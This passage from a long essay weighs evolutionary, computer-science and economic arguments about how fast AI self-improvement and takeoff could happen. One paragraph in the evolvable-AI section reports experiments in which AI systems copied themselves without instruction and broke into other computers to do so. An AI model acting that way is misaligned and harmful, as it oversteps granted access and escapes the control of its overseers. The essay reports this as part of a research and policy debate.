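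Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI could speed up AI research, or it could run its own experiments and train on the results. Pope expects either to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly introduce a process many thousands of times faster than the one before it. Both possibilities would be reasons to study AI research directly, and the history of apes would no longer be evidence for or against a fast takeoff.

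### How well does anyone understand the human jump?

Pope's critics think this account is historically wrong. Young animals learn from their parents, inherit microbes from them and live in the dams and burrows they built. In some regions of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which might help it learn by imitation. The critics ask why most of the benefit of passing on knowledge went unused for so long if it was so valuable and monkeys already had some of the means.

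One answer is that copying an action is different from improving it and passing on the improvement. A beaver that grows up behind a dam hasn't received instructions for building a better one. This distinction saves much of Pope's argument but doesn't explain why culture began to accumulate when it did.

The critics suggest that the important event may have been the start of cultural evolution, a second search process in which ideas vary, spread and compete. That search found fire, symbolic language and trade quickly by the standards of genetic evolution. In the critics' deliberately fanciful example, an early human who repeats exactly the right 128 bits of information gains a magic spell and a 50% advantage in survival and reproduction. Our ancestors might already have been able to pass on far more than 128 bits without having found the right ones. Progress would then depend on a lucky discovery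 and could be very sudden. Nobody knows whether culture began more like this or through a more gradual improvement in teaching.

AI may also have its own bottleneck. Critics noted in 2023 that when a user explained something new to GPT-4, it did not retain the information in the next conversation. A system that retained what it learned while working and shared it among millions of copies might gain something comparable to culture.

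Pope argues that culture would have caused the human jump whether or not intelligence has a general tendency to jump. If the human jump was equally likely either way, it isn't evidence for the tendency. But suppose it was certain with the tendency and only 50% likely without it. Someone who thought the tendency was 20% likely to exist should then raise that to 33%. This change is real but not large, and its size depends on how confident you are that culture alone explains the human jump. Pope needs to be nearly certain of that, and the evidence about early humans doesn't justify such certainty.

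### What the comparison can support

Ho separates three things that people often combine when they compare AI with evolution: the process that searches for a mind, the mind it finds, and that mind's effect on the world. AI could resemble evolution in one of these respects and not in the others. For example, brains might have improved smoothly while their effect on the world jumped. Ho lists many likenesses and differences, and several of them bear on takeoff:

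| Fact about evolution | What it suggests about AI | Why it doesn't settle takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|
| A blind search produced general intelligence | People can probably build it too | Only a species that became intelligent can ask, so the search may have been very lucky |
| All of evolution used perhaps 10^41 operations | A rough upper limit on the computing power required | Developers may need far less, and could get there gradually or suddenly |
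| Animals with more neurons can often do more | Larger networks should have more abilities | Elephants have more neurons than people |
| People pulled ahead of other apes quickly | A small change can have a large effect | Selection may have changed direction |
| Skulls limit brain size and nerves are slow | AI can grow and copy itself in ways that brains can't | It isn't clear when these advantages would start to matter |

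Ho scored each similarity and difference by how confidently it could be classified. The short time in which people pulled ahead scored 4 out of 5 as a similarity, and the change in selection pressures scored 4 out of 5 as a difference, even though the two point in opposite directions. Ho concludes that evolution is useful for showing that something is plausible, but that using it as stronger evidence would require a much better understanding of the mechanisms. This seems right, because the human case is a good reason not to rule out a jump in AI, but we can't estimate how likely one is from a single case with a disputed cause.

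### Hard steps

In 1983 the astrophysicist Brandon Carter put the problem of luck in mathematical form. He asked why intelligent life appeared so late in Earth's habitable period, and suggested that evolution had to get through several very unlikely steps. If each step would normally take much longer than the time available, the chance of completing all k steps by time t is roughly proportional to t^k. With six steps, doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely.

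Successes therefore tend to come late. On the rare planets that complete six hard steps in time, the last step happens on average six sevenths of the way through the habitable period. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another billion, so people appeared with about 18% of the time left. That is close to the one seventh, or 14%, that the model predicts. Carter's six steps were the origin of life, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilization.

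*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by Mills and colleagues, questions whether intelligent life required very unlikely steps. People may have appeared late because Earth's environment only recently became suitable for them. This would affect forecasts based on the model, because a step delayed by unsuitable conditions can follow soon after they improve, while a very unlikely step may still take a long time.

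The economist Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, takes the model from what he describes as evolutionary biology and applies it to economic growth. He identifies six hard steps before industry: a large population, skilled people, smaller families, suitable institutions, a scientific culture and cheap energy. He compares industrial growth to cancer, where a cell must accumulate several mutations before it multiplies out of control.

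The evidence for six steps is weak. When Naudé fitted Carter's formula to estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1700, he got an exponent of 0.6 instead of 6. He then kept the assumption of six steps and calculated new output figures to match it. The formula also gives the chance that something has happened by a given date, and there is no clear reason why the size of an economy should follow it. Anything that grows as the sixth power of time has a returns exponent of 5/6, so its percentage growth slows.

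Naudé's forecast about AI is independent of the hard steps. He assumes that superintelligent AI raises economic growth to 35% a year and that energy use grows almost as fast, and calculates that waste heat would boil the oceans in about 26 years. He sets energy growth at 31.5% a year but divides by 35%, and his stated inputs would give 30 years instead. The result is a physical ceiling of the kind Roberts describes. Because he assumes fast growth, the calculation doesn't test whether AI would cause it.

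Naudé also cites biologists who warn against extrapolating growth. The ecologist William Rees compares industrial society to the "plague phase" of a species that multiplies rapidly until food shortages, disease or predators cut its numbers. Indrė Žliobaitė and colleagues found in the fossil record that groups of related species typically rise to a single peak and then decline. These objections concern endless growth in human numbers and consumption. They apply to AI only to the extent that it depends on resources that run short, and they don't show how far AI could advance first.

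### Major transitions and evolvable AI

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified eight major transitions in evolution, including the origin of chromosomes, complex cells and human language. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* explains that they were interested in changes to inheritance and organization that opened up new possibilities for later evolution. Chromosomes, for example, may have evolved because linking genes together reduced conflict between them, but they later made complex networks of genes possible. Similarly, a technique that engineers adopted just to save money could later make much more capable AI possible.

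Biologists disagree about which changes count as major evolutionary transitions. Many now require that previously independent creatures become parts of a larger individual, and Mills and colleagues note that the move from primate to human societies doesn't meet this criterion. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* similarly distinguishes changes in how information is stored from the appearance of a new unit that natural selection can act on. AI could be a major transition in the first sense without being one in the second. Neither sense implies a timetable.

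In a 2026 paper, Szathmáry and two colleagues applied the idea to AI. They warned that evolvable AI, meaning systems that copy themselves with inherited variation and undergo selection, could bring about a new major transition. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) describe that paper's distinction between "breeder" settings, where people control which systems reproduce, and open "ecosystem" settings, where they don't. Rana and Singh want regulators to have measurable tests for when a system has become evolvable.

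Selection could work much faster on software than on animals. If one version of an AI made 10% more copies of itself per generation than its rivals, it would grow from 1% of the population to 99% in about 96 generations. That would take about 2,400 years if a generation lasted 25 years, but just over three months if it lasted a day. Selection only spreads versions that already exist, so how quickly abilities improve also depends on how often copying produces a better version.

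The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that the danger wasn't as close as the paper suggested. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in which they broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that these abilities didn't evolve, but argue that the abilities could allow evolution to begin. They want immediate regulation because the possible harm is so great. They are much more careful about timing, and say that any speculation calls for "restrained confidence", since AI development is secretive and feedback could speed it up.

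### Henrich on collective brains

Henrich's work supports part of the case for a fast takeoff. He describes a society as a "collective brain" whose ability to innovate depends on how many people it has and how well they are connected. This resembles Kremer's model, in which more people produce more ideas. AI systems could greatly increase both numbers and connections, because everything a system has learned can be copied and systems can communicate much faster than people can.

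When the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, made this argument, Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to expand the collective brain but said, "I don't have strong opinions about any of this." He wondered what would happen when training data ran out. He also worried that AI systems might be too similar and copy one another too faithfully, since many human inventions began with a copying mistake or a chance meeting. One study found that Silicon Valley companies were more likely to cite each other's patents if their employees went to the same coffee shops.

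Henrich's account of the Industrial Revolution gives another reason not to predict innovation from population size alone. In 1500 China had at least 100 million people and England about 3 million, but England industrialized first. Henrich attributes this to the way people and ideas moved around Europe, through towns, guilds, universities and monasteries. A billion copies of one AI would be a huge population with perfect communication, but they might all think of the same things and make the same mistakes. Developers could create many different versions, which Henrich thought might solve the problem.

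## Computer scientists: self-improving programs, trend lines and limits of computation

Unlike an animal, which can't redesign its own brain, a program can work on its own code. Programmers have used compilers this way for decades. A compiler turns the code that people write into instructions a machine can run. If you change a compiler so that it produces faster programs, you can run it on its own code and get a faster compiler. But the new compiler does the same job, only sooner, so running it on that code again just produces an identical copy. An intelligence explosion requires each new version to find improvements that the last one couldn't, or to find them faster.

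In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, showed how that might happen. In Ord's retelling, the model starts from Moore's law, the observation that chips double in capacity about every two years. Suppose AI takes over the research behind Moore's law and runs on the chips it helps to design. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This corresponds to a returns exponent p of 2 in the growth equation.

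The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that a singularity requires much less than this. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, all the generations together take only about 1.6 times as long as the first one did. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time has no limit and there is no singularity.

The idea of an intelligence explosion is no longer fringe among computer scientists. In September 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could trigger one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already written in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that AI would eventually do this research from end to end.

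### Software, chips and factories

AI can help improve AI in several ways, and some take much longer than others. Tom Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run AI on existing chips. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine and transport materials and build more chip factories.

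| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10^5 times with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. They put the chance of acceleration at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

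The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. That already makes p equal to 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it further. There is no such simple argument for software, so Davidson and colleagues rely on an estimate that doubling research effort yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Growth accelerates when this ratio is above 1. Bloom's team put the same kind of ratio at 0.32 for the US economy.

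If software twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, and they never duplicate one another's work, then at a ratio of 1.2 each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the last. At 3.6 it takes 39% less, but at 0.4 it takes 2.8 times as long, so the estimate is compatible with both runaway progress and a rapid stall. Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist, is more pessimistic, calculating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

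A software explosion could also stop early. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and growth speeds up again only after AI improves chips and factories. In another, software improves a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the other delays.

Davidson and colleagues think AI progress could conceivably become 100 times as fast as it has recently been, with the effective computing power behind AI doubling every day or so. Engineers can make some improvements to a finished model in a day. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and their brains double with them, which shows that nature can multiply computing power that quickly, though a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs. Ord doubts that the fastest self-improvement loops would get far by themselves, because an AI that keeps rewriting the software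 around a model will probably run out of improvements unless the model also changes.

### Thorstad on the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may reach roughly human-level intelligence, but questions whether explosive growth would follow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The growth equation gives the same figures when p is about 1.8. Thorstad argues that such an unusual forecast requires very good evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it.

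The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer will produce a proportionally more intelligent machine. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

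Thorstad expects growth to slow because good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent so much more on that research. Even a slow decline in productivity would become large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

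But AI labor would compound too, and judging by the chip figures, it could compound much faster. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. In Solomonoff's model, each doubling also doubles the amount of research the AI can do. Adding the decline in research productivity that Thorstad describes to that model delays the singularity from 4 years to only about 4.7.

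This calculation treats all research as thinking, but chip companies also spent money on laboratories and equipment, which AI can't double just by thinking faster. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is therefore stronger than the argument about ideas. Someone still has to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and a single slow process can hold up the rest.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at most linear growth in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

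Ord replies that whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 means about 100 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds of winning, and neither scale is obviously the right one. Takeoff depends on how much faster a better AI can do AI research, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

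Thorstad is also disputing a very strong claim, that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A takeoff can be dangerously fast even if that claim is false. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year without an intelligence explosion.

### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so improving only the brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He also argued that no single person could build a human-level AI, though civilization might, using books, computers and the work of countless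 people. He concluded that one AI, like one person, could not build something more intelligent than itself. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

The argument is weak where it compares an AI to one person, because a million copies of an AI that share their work are more like a civilization. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), the computer scientist Boaz Barak shared Chollet's dislike of treating intelligence as a superpower, but thought that simulating a larger and faster population of even average people would speed up science. Yudkowsky added that people combine their thinking badly. For example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online with the help of four chess masters.

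Chollet also used the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to the theorem, no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a coin has landed heads twice. If every possible sequence of flips is equally likely, the next flip is still 50–50, and learning from past flips doesn't help. But if the coin may be biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely, the chance of another head is 3 in 4. Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, so methods that look for them can work across a very wide range of problems. This fully answers the argument from the theorem, which would otherwise also imply that people are no more generally intelligent than octopuses.

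Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. It shows that a machine doesn't always need a civilization's accumulated knowledge. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games against itself and the result of each one is clear. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has also relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that progress may level off on tasks whose answers it can't.

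Chollet's best evidence is the history of science, which he argues has progressed only linearly even though it builds on its own results. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent decades but blamed bureaucracy. Barak thought science was accelerating, because physics improves computers and computers improve physics. Whoever is right, people have done the research so far, and the number of researchers can't double whenever their tools improve.

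### Trend lines

The number of transistors on a chip grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, doubling about every two years. This trend, known as Moore's law, is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Computer scientists got used to planning around that line, and some used it to predict AI. In 1999 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, extended Moore's law, and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

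Researchers later drew similar lines for the computing power used to train AI models. Scaling laws relate this computing power to a model's error in predicting its data, and they are straight lines when both axes are logarithmic. For example, if error falls as the 0.05th power of computing power, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 11%. METR, an organization that evaluates AI, tracks the length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long the tasks take people. The AI 2027 scenario describes its forecast up to 2026 as relying heavily on "extrapolating straight lines on compute scale ups, algorithmic improvements, and benchmark performance", in a passage that *Existential and/or Normal Technology* quotes.

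Anyone who extends a trend line assumes that whatever produced it will continue. Moore's law looked steady on a graph, but sustaining it took eighteen times as much research by the end as at the start. Similarly, if each step along a scaling law requires ten times as much computing power, the trend continues only while somebody pays for the extra computing power.

The measure also has to keep the same meaning as AI improves. Ord compares METR's task lengths to the average time a machine runs before it fails. An AI that gets 99% of its steps right fails about once in 100 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right fails about once in 1,000. At 100% it never fails, so the average becomes infinite, even though accuracy is only one percentage point higher than at 99%. Such an AI could do the test perfectly and still be worse than people at learning or creative work.

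A straight line on a logarithmic scale is also an exponential, as if p were 1, so extending it doesn't give an intelligence explosion. In AI 2027, the trend lines lead to an AI that can write code better than any person, and self-improvement drives progress after that. The trend lines mostly determine when the takeoff starts, while assumptions about feedback determine how fast it goes, so a correct forecast of the start would be little evidence for the forecast of the speed.

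In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree and badly for tasks it can't do at all. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It didn't include answering questions, programming or mathematics, so anyone extending its trends would have missed the abilities that mattered most by 2025.

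Erdil started from the brain instead. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations by the age of 30, and developers already train models with more than that, so the missing piece is an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil assumed that finding one would take between 10^30 and 10^45 operations, with each power of ten equally likely. If total computing grew a thousandfold by 2030, it would cover 3 of those 15 powers, a 20% chance. Erdil halved this to allow for errors in the model, then said the real chance was significantly higher because developers can use extra computing power to make up for a worse algorithm. Forecasters can use this method to anticipate abilities that no trend line shows yet, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed range, which nobody can measure.

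Economists also extrapolate. Erdil thinks they often prefer this method, and gives Hanson as an example. In 2012 Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come in 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps less and less as the rest of the job comes to dominate. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

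1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If nine hours of a ten-hour job are made a hundred times faster, they shrink to 5.4 minutes, but the other hour remains, so the job takes 65.4 minutes and is 9.2 times faster overall. Making the same nine hours a thousand times faster raises this only to 9.9, and no further speedup of those hours can raise it above 10. Shortening the remaining hour helps much more. Halving it, with the rest still a hundred times faster, makes the whole job 17 times faster.

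The same arithmetic applies to self-improving AI. If developing a new model takes nine months of research and three months of training, infinitely fast researchers would make the process only four times faster. To speed it up further, they would have to shorten the training as well. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that the supply of data could also be a bottleneck.

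Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but researchers can change how they work. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster, without faster computers, might make progress 50 times faster. If the job stayed the same, that speedup would require thinking to take up 98% of the original time. Yudkowsky expected researchers to shorten the slow part by running smaller experiments that use less computing power. Similarly, output in the economists' ten-task example rises much more if displaced workers move to the last task. Amdahl's law is a good reason to ask which part of AI research is slowest, but the limit it gives no longer applies once somebody finds a way around that part.

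### Do hard problems limit self-improvement?

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that faster computers hardly help. If a problem with n variables takes 2^n steps, a computer twice as fast can handle one more variable in the same time, and one a million times as fast can handle about 20 more. If improving AI meant solving problems like this, exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in AI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh lists computational complexity among several reasons a singularity might never come. Ord makes the more limited point that even a perfect reasoner might face predictions too complex to compute.

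Computer scientists call a method for solving a problem efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give efficient methods for solving every problem in NP.

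Until October 2026, a widely used conjecture called the exponential time hypothesis would have justified an exponential limit. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI proved it false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in the new algorithm as roughly n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model also found a refutation, published in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

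This removes one basis for a limit, but 3-SAT is still hard. If you use base-2 logarithms and ignore the hidden constants, the new exponent is 97% of n for a million variables, and about two thirds of n for 10^30 variables. The algorithm also does not improve on existing methods for other famous problems in NP. The best methods for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of n cities, still take roughly 2^n steps.

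The refutation also shows how weak the evidence for such limits can be. Two other conjectures were refuted the same month. One was about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other was about finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces an unpublished draft from two years earlier about why people believed them. Many researchers had tried and failed to find faster methods, and the conjectures seemed true. Human failure is poor evidence about what a better researcher could do. But refuting such a conjecture may make little practical difference. Lowering the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.999 would refute the 3SUM conjecture but save only about 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, ignoring constants.

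Other results from the same autumn established new limits. In October OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, this implies that for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation. Suppose you want to split the members of a network so that as many links as possible run between the two groups. An efficient algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Unless P equals NP, no AI can efficiently guarantee more, however intelligent it is. This limit applies only to guarantees that cover every network, so an AI could still do much better on most of the networks people care about.

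In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a limit that doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. They showed that computing the permanent of a matrix requires arithmetic circuits that grow faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. Computer scientists had seen this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

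Another November result is more directly relevant to AI, because most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication. The usual method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, a result that Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. For matrices with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 3 to 9/4 cuts the number of steps by a factor of 1,000, though hidden overhead could cancel much of that gain. The proof therefore limits how few steps one of AI's basic operations can take, but that limit may be far below the number engineers use now.

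These theorems are about exact answers, guaranteed approximations or very large problems, and improving AI may not require any of these. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with only three units can be NP-hard in the worst case. Engineers still train networks with billions of connections, because they need a good result on ordinary data, not the best possible result on every dataset. People also made all their scientific progress under the same mathematical limits. Someone who expects complexity to stop self-improvement would need to name a hard problem that AI research can't avoid or approximate, and none of the 2026 results identifies one.

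### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton, but their forecast depends on the same idea as the economists' dynamo analogy. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) accepts that AI may be as transformative as electricity or the internet, which it also calls "normal". They expect AI's effects to take decades.

In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan describes the method as "Applying diffusion-of-innovations theory to AI". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as AI code editors. Diffusion begins when individuals use AI to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt to what the technology can do. Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. This is a good objection to economic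 forecasts that rely on trend lines in test scores, because the scores measure only invention.

Narayanan and Kapoor also drew on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studies how the spread of technology affects competition between countries. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a debate in May 2025 between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027. Lifland found slow diffusion plausible but less likely. He thought the pursuit of profit and competition between the US and China would remove many obstacles. In AI 2027, both countries set up special economic zones with fewer restrictions. Kapoor expected people to keep an important role in checking what AI does, while Lifland thought this role would last only until AI became better at it.

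Some people who expect a fast takeoff accept part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Patel, who predicts superintelligence by 2030, agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. But Patel treats this as a technical limitation that better AI could overcome. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on institutions, which have to change even when the technology works.

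Their argument, like the economists' argument about diffusion, is a poor guide to a takeoff inside AI companies, where the inventors are also the users. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who used chatbots for short pieces of code from 2023 and had agents writing entire files by 2025 or 2026. No regulator had to approve the change, and the company didn't have to persuade any customers. But programming is unusually easy to automate, so hospitals and schools may still take decades to adopt AI.

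Many readers became interested in Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. The two found this strange and explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their thesis was a general account of how technology changes society, not a reaction to one release. By the same reasoning, an impressive model wouldn't refute it. Evidence against it would have to come from organizations changing how they work much faster than factories adopted electric motors.

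## Whether a forecaster's field predicts the forecast

Ben Casselman of The New York Times, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), wrote that people in Silicon Valley assume AI will soon transform work, while economists have often discussed it with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness". Published forecasts seem to support this contrast. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), economists and AI researchers have predicted that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade.

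But few people publish forecasts, and those who do may have unusually strong views. Asking many people from each field the same questions is more informative. Surveys that do this find much smaller differences between fields, and they leave it unclear whether a forecaster's training causes even those.

### Economists, AI experts and everyone else

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public about the future of the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

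Respondents first gave the growth they expected, then forecast growth under each of three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly people would adopt it.

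| Group | Average chance given to rapid AI progress | Median growth forecast, 2025–29 | Median for 2045–49, after rapid AI progress | Middle half of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 3.1–10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 3.1–7.0% |

Economists and AI experts agree almost exactly about economic growth over the next few years. Their expectations for 2045–49 are also close, with a median of 2.5% a year among economists and 3.0% among AI experts. A large gap appears only when they assume rapid AI progress, with forecasts of 3.5% and 5.3% a year. The economy would double in 20 years at the lower rate and in 13 at the higher.

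Even then, AI experts differ more from one another than they do from economists. A quarter of them forecast growth of 3.1% or less, and another quarter forecast 10% or more. The medians are also uncertain because the samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of 3.0% to 4.0% for economists and 3.5% to 7.0% for AI experts. No group's median comes near the 30% a year that defines explosive growth.

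Knowing whether a forecaster is an economist or an AI expert helps very little in guessing their growth forecast. If the two groups had very different expectations, their combined forecasts would have a wider spread than either group's alone, but the combined spread falls between the two. For growth in 2025–29, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.49 percentage points for economists, 1.51 for AI experts and 1.50 for the two groups together. For 2045–49, the figures are 2.17, 2.29 and 2.24.

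However, the survey may have hidden some real differences. It displayed past growth rates prominently, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled the forecasts towards the historical average. The groups also differed about who would benefit from growth. After rapid AI progress, AI experts expected faster economic growth than economists did, but a lower income for a typical household in 2050 ($95,000 compared with $100,000) and a smaller share of economic output for workers (40% compared with 45%).

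### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Two economists might forecast different growth rates because they disagree about how good AI will get, or about what a given AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separated these disagreements with a method called variance decomposition. Suppose you pick a level of AI progress at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that economist considers possible. If you repeat this many times, the growth rates will vary, and the method calculates how much of the variation comes from each of the three picks.

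They illustrate it with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Both are also somewhat unsure what growth would be in each scenario.

| Source of variation in the growth forecasts | Two imaginary forecasters | Real economists, 2025–29 |
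|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about AI progress | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 11% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in the real economists' forecasts comes from individuals' uncertainty about their own forecasts. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, and disagreement about AI's effects accounts for about 50 times as much variation as disagreement about AI progress. AI experts show the same pattern, with disagreement about effects accounting for 14.3% of the variation and disagreement about progress for 0.5%.

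Economists disagree about AI despite the 0.3%. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. These differences hardly affect their growth forecasts because most of them think AI progress has little effect on growth. For 2025–29, the economists' median growth forecast is 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its chance from 7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to expected growth. If it added 27 points, as in an economic explosion, the same change would add 3.5 points.

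The result therefore depends on a sample in which few people expect an explosion. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate. The cap is reasonable for describing typical opinion, but it reduces the influence of the people who think AI progress matters most.

### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham, an economist, thinks forecasters mostly agree about how quickly people will adopt AI and how well it can replace human work, but disagree about how fast AI will improve.

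The economists' papers give this view some support, because Jones and Tonetti differ from Besiroglu mainly over how soon machines will do every essential task.

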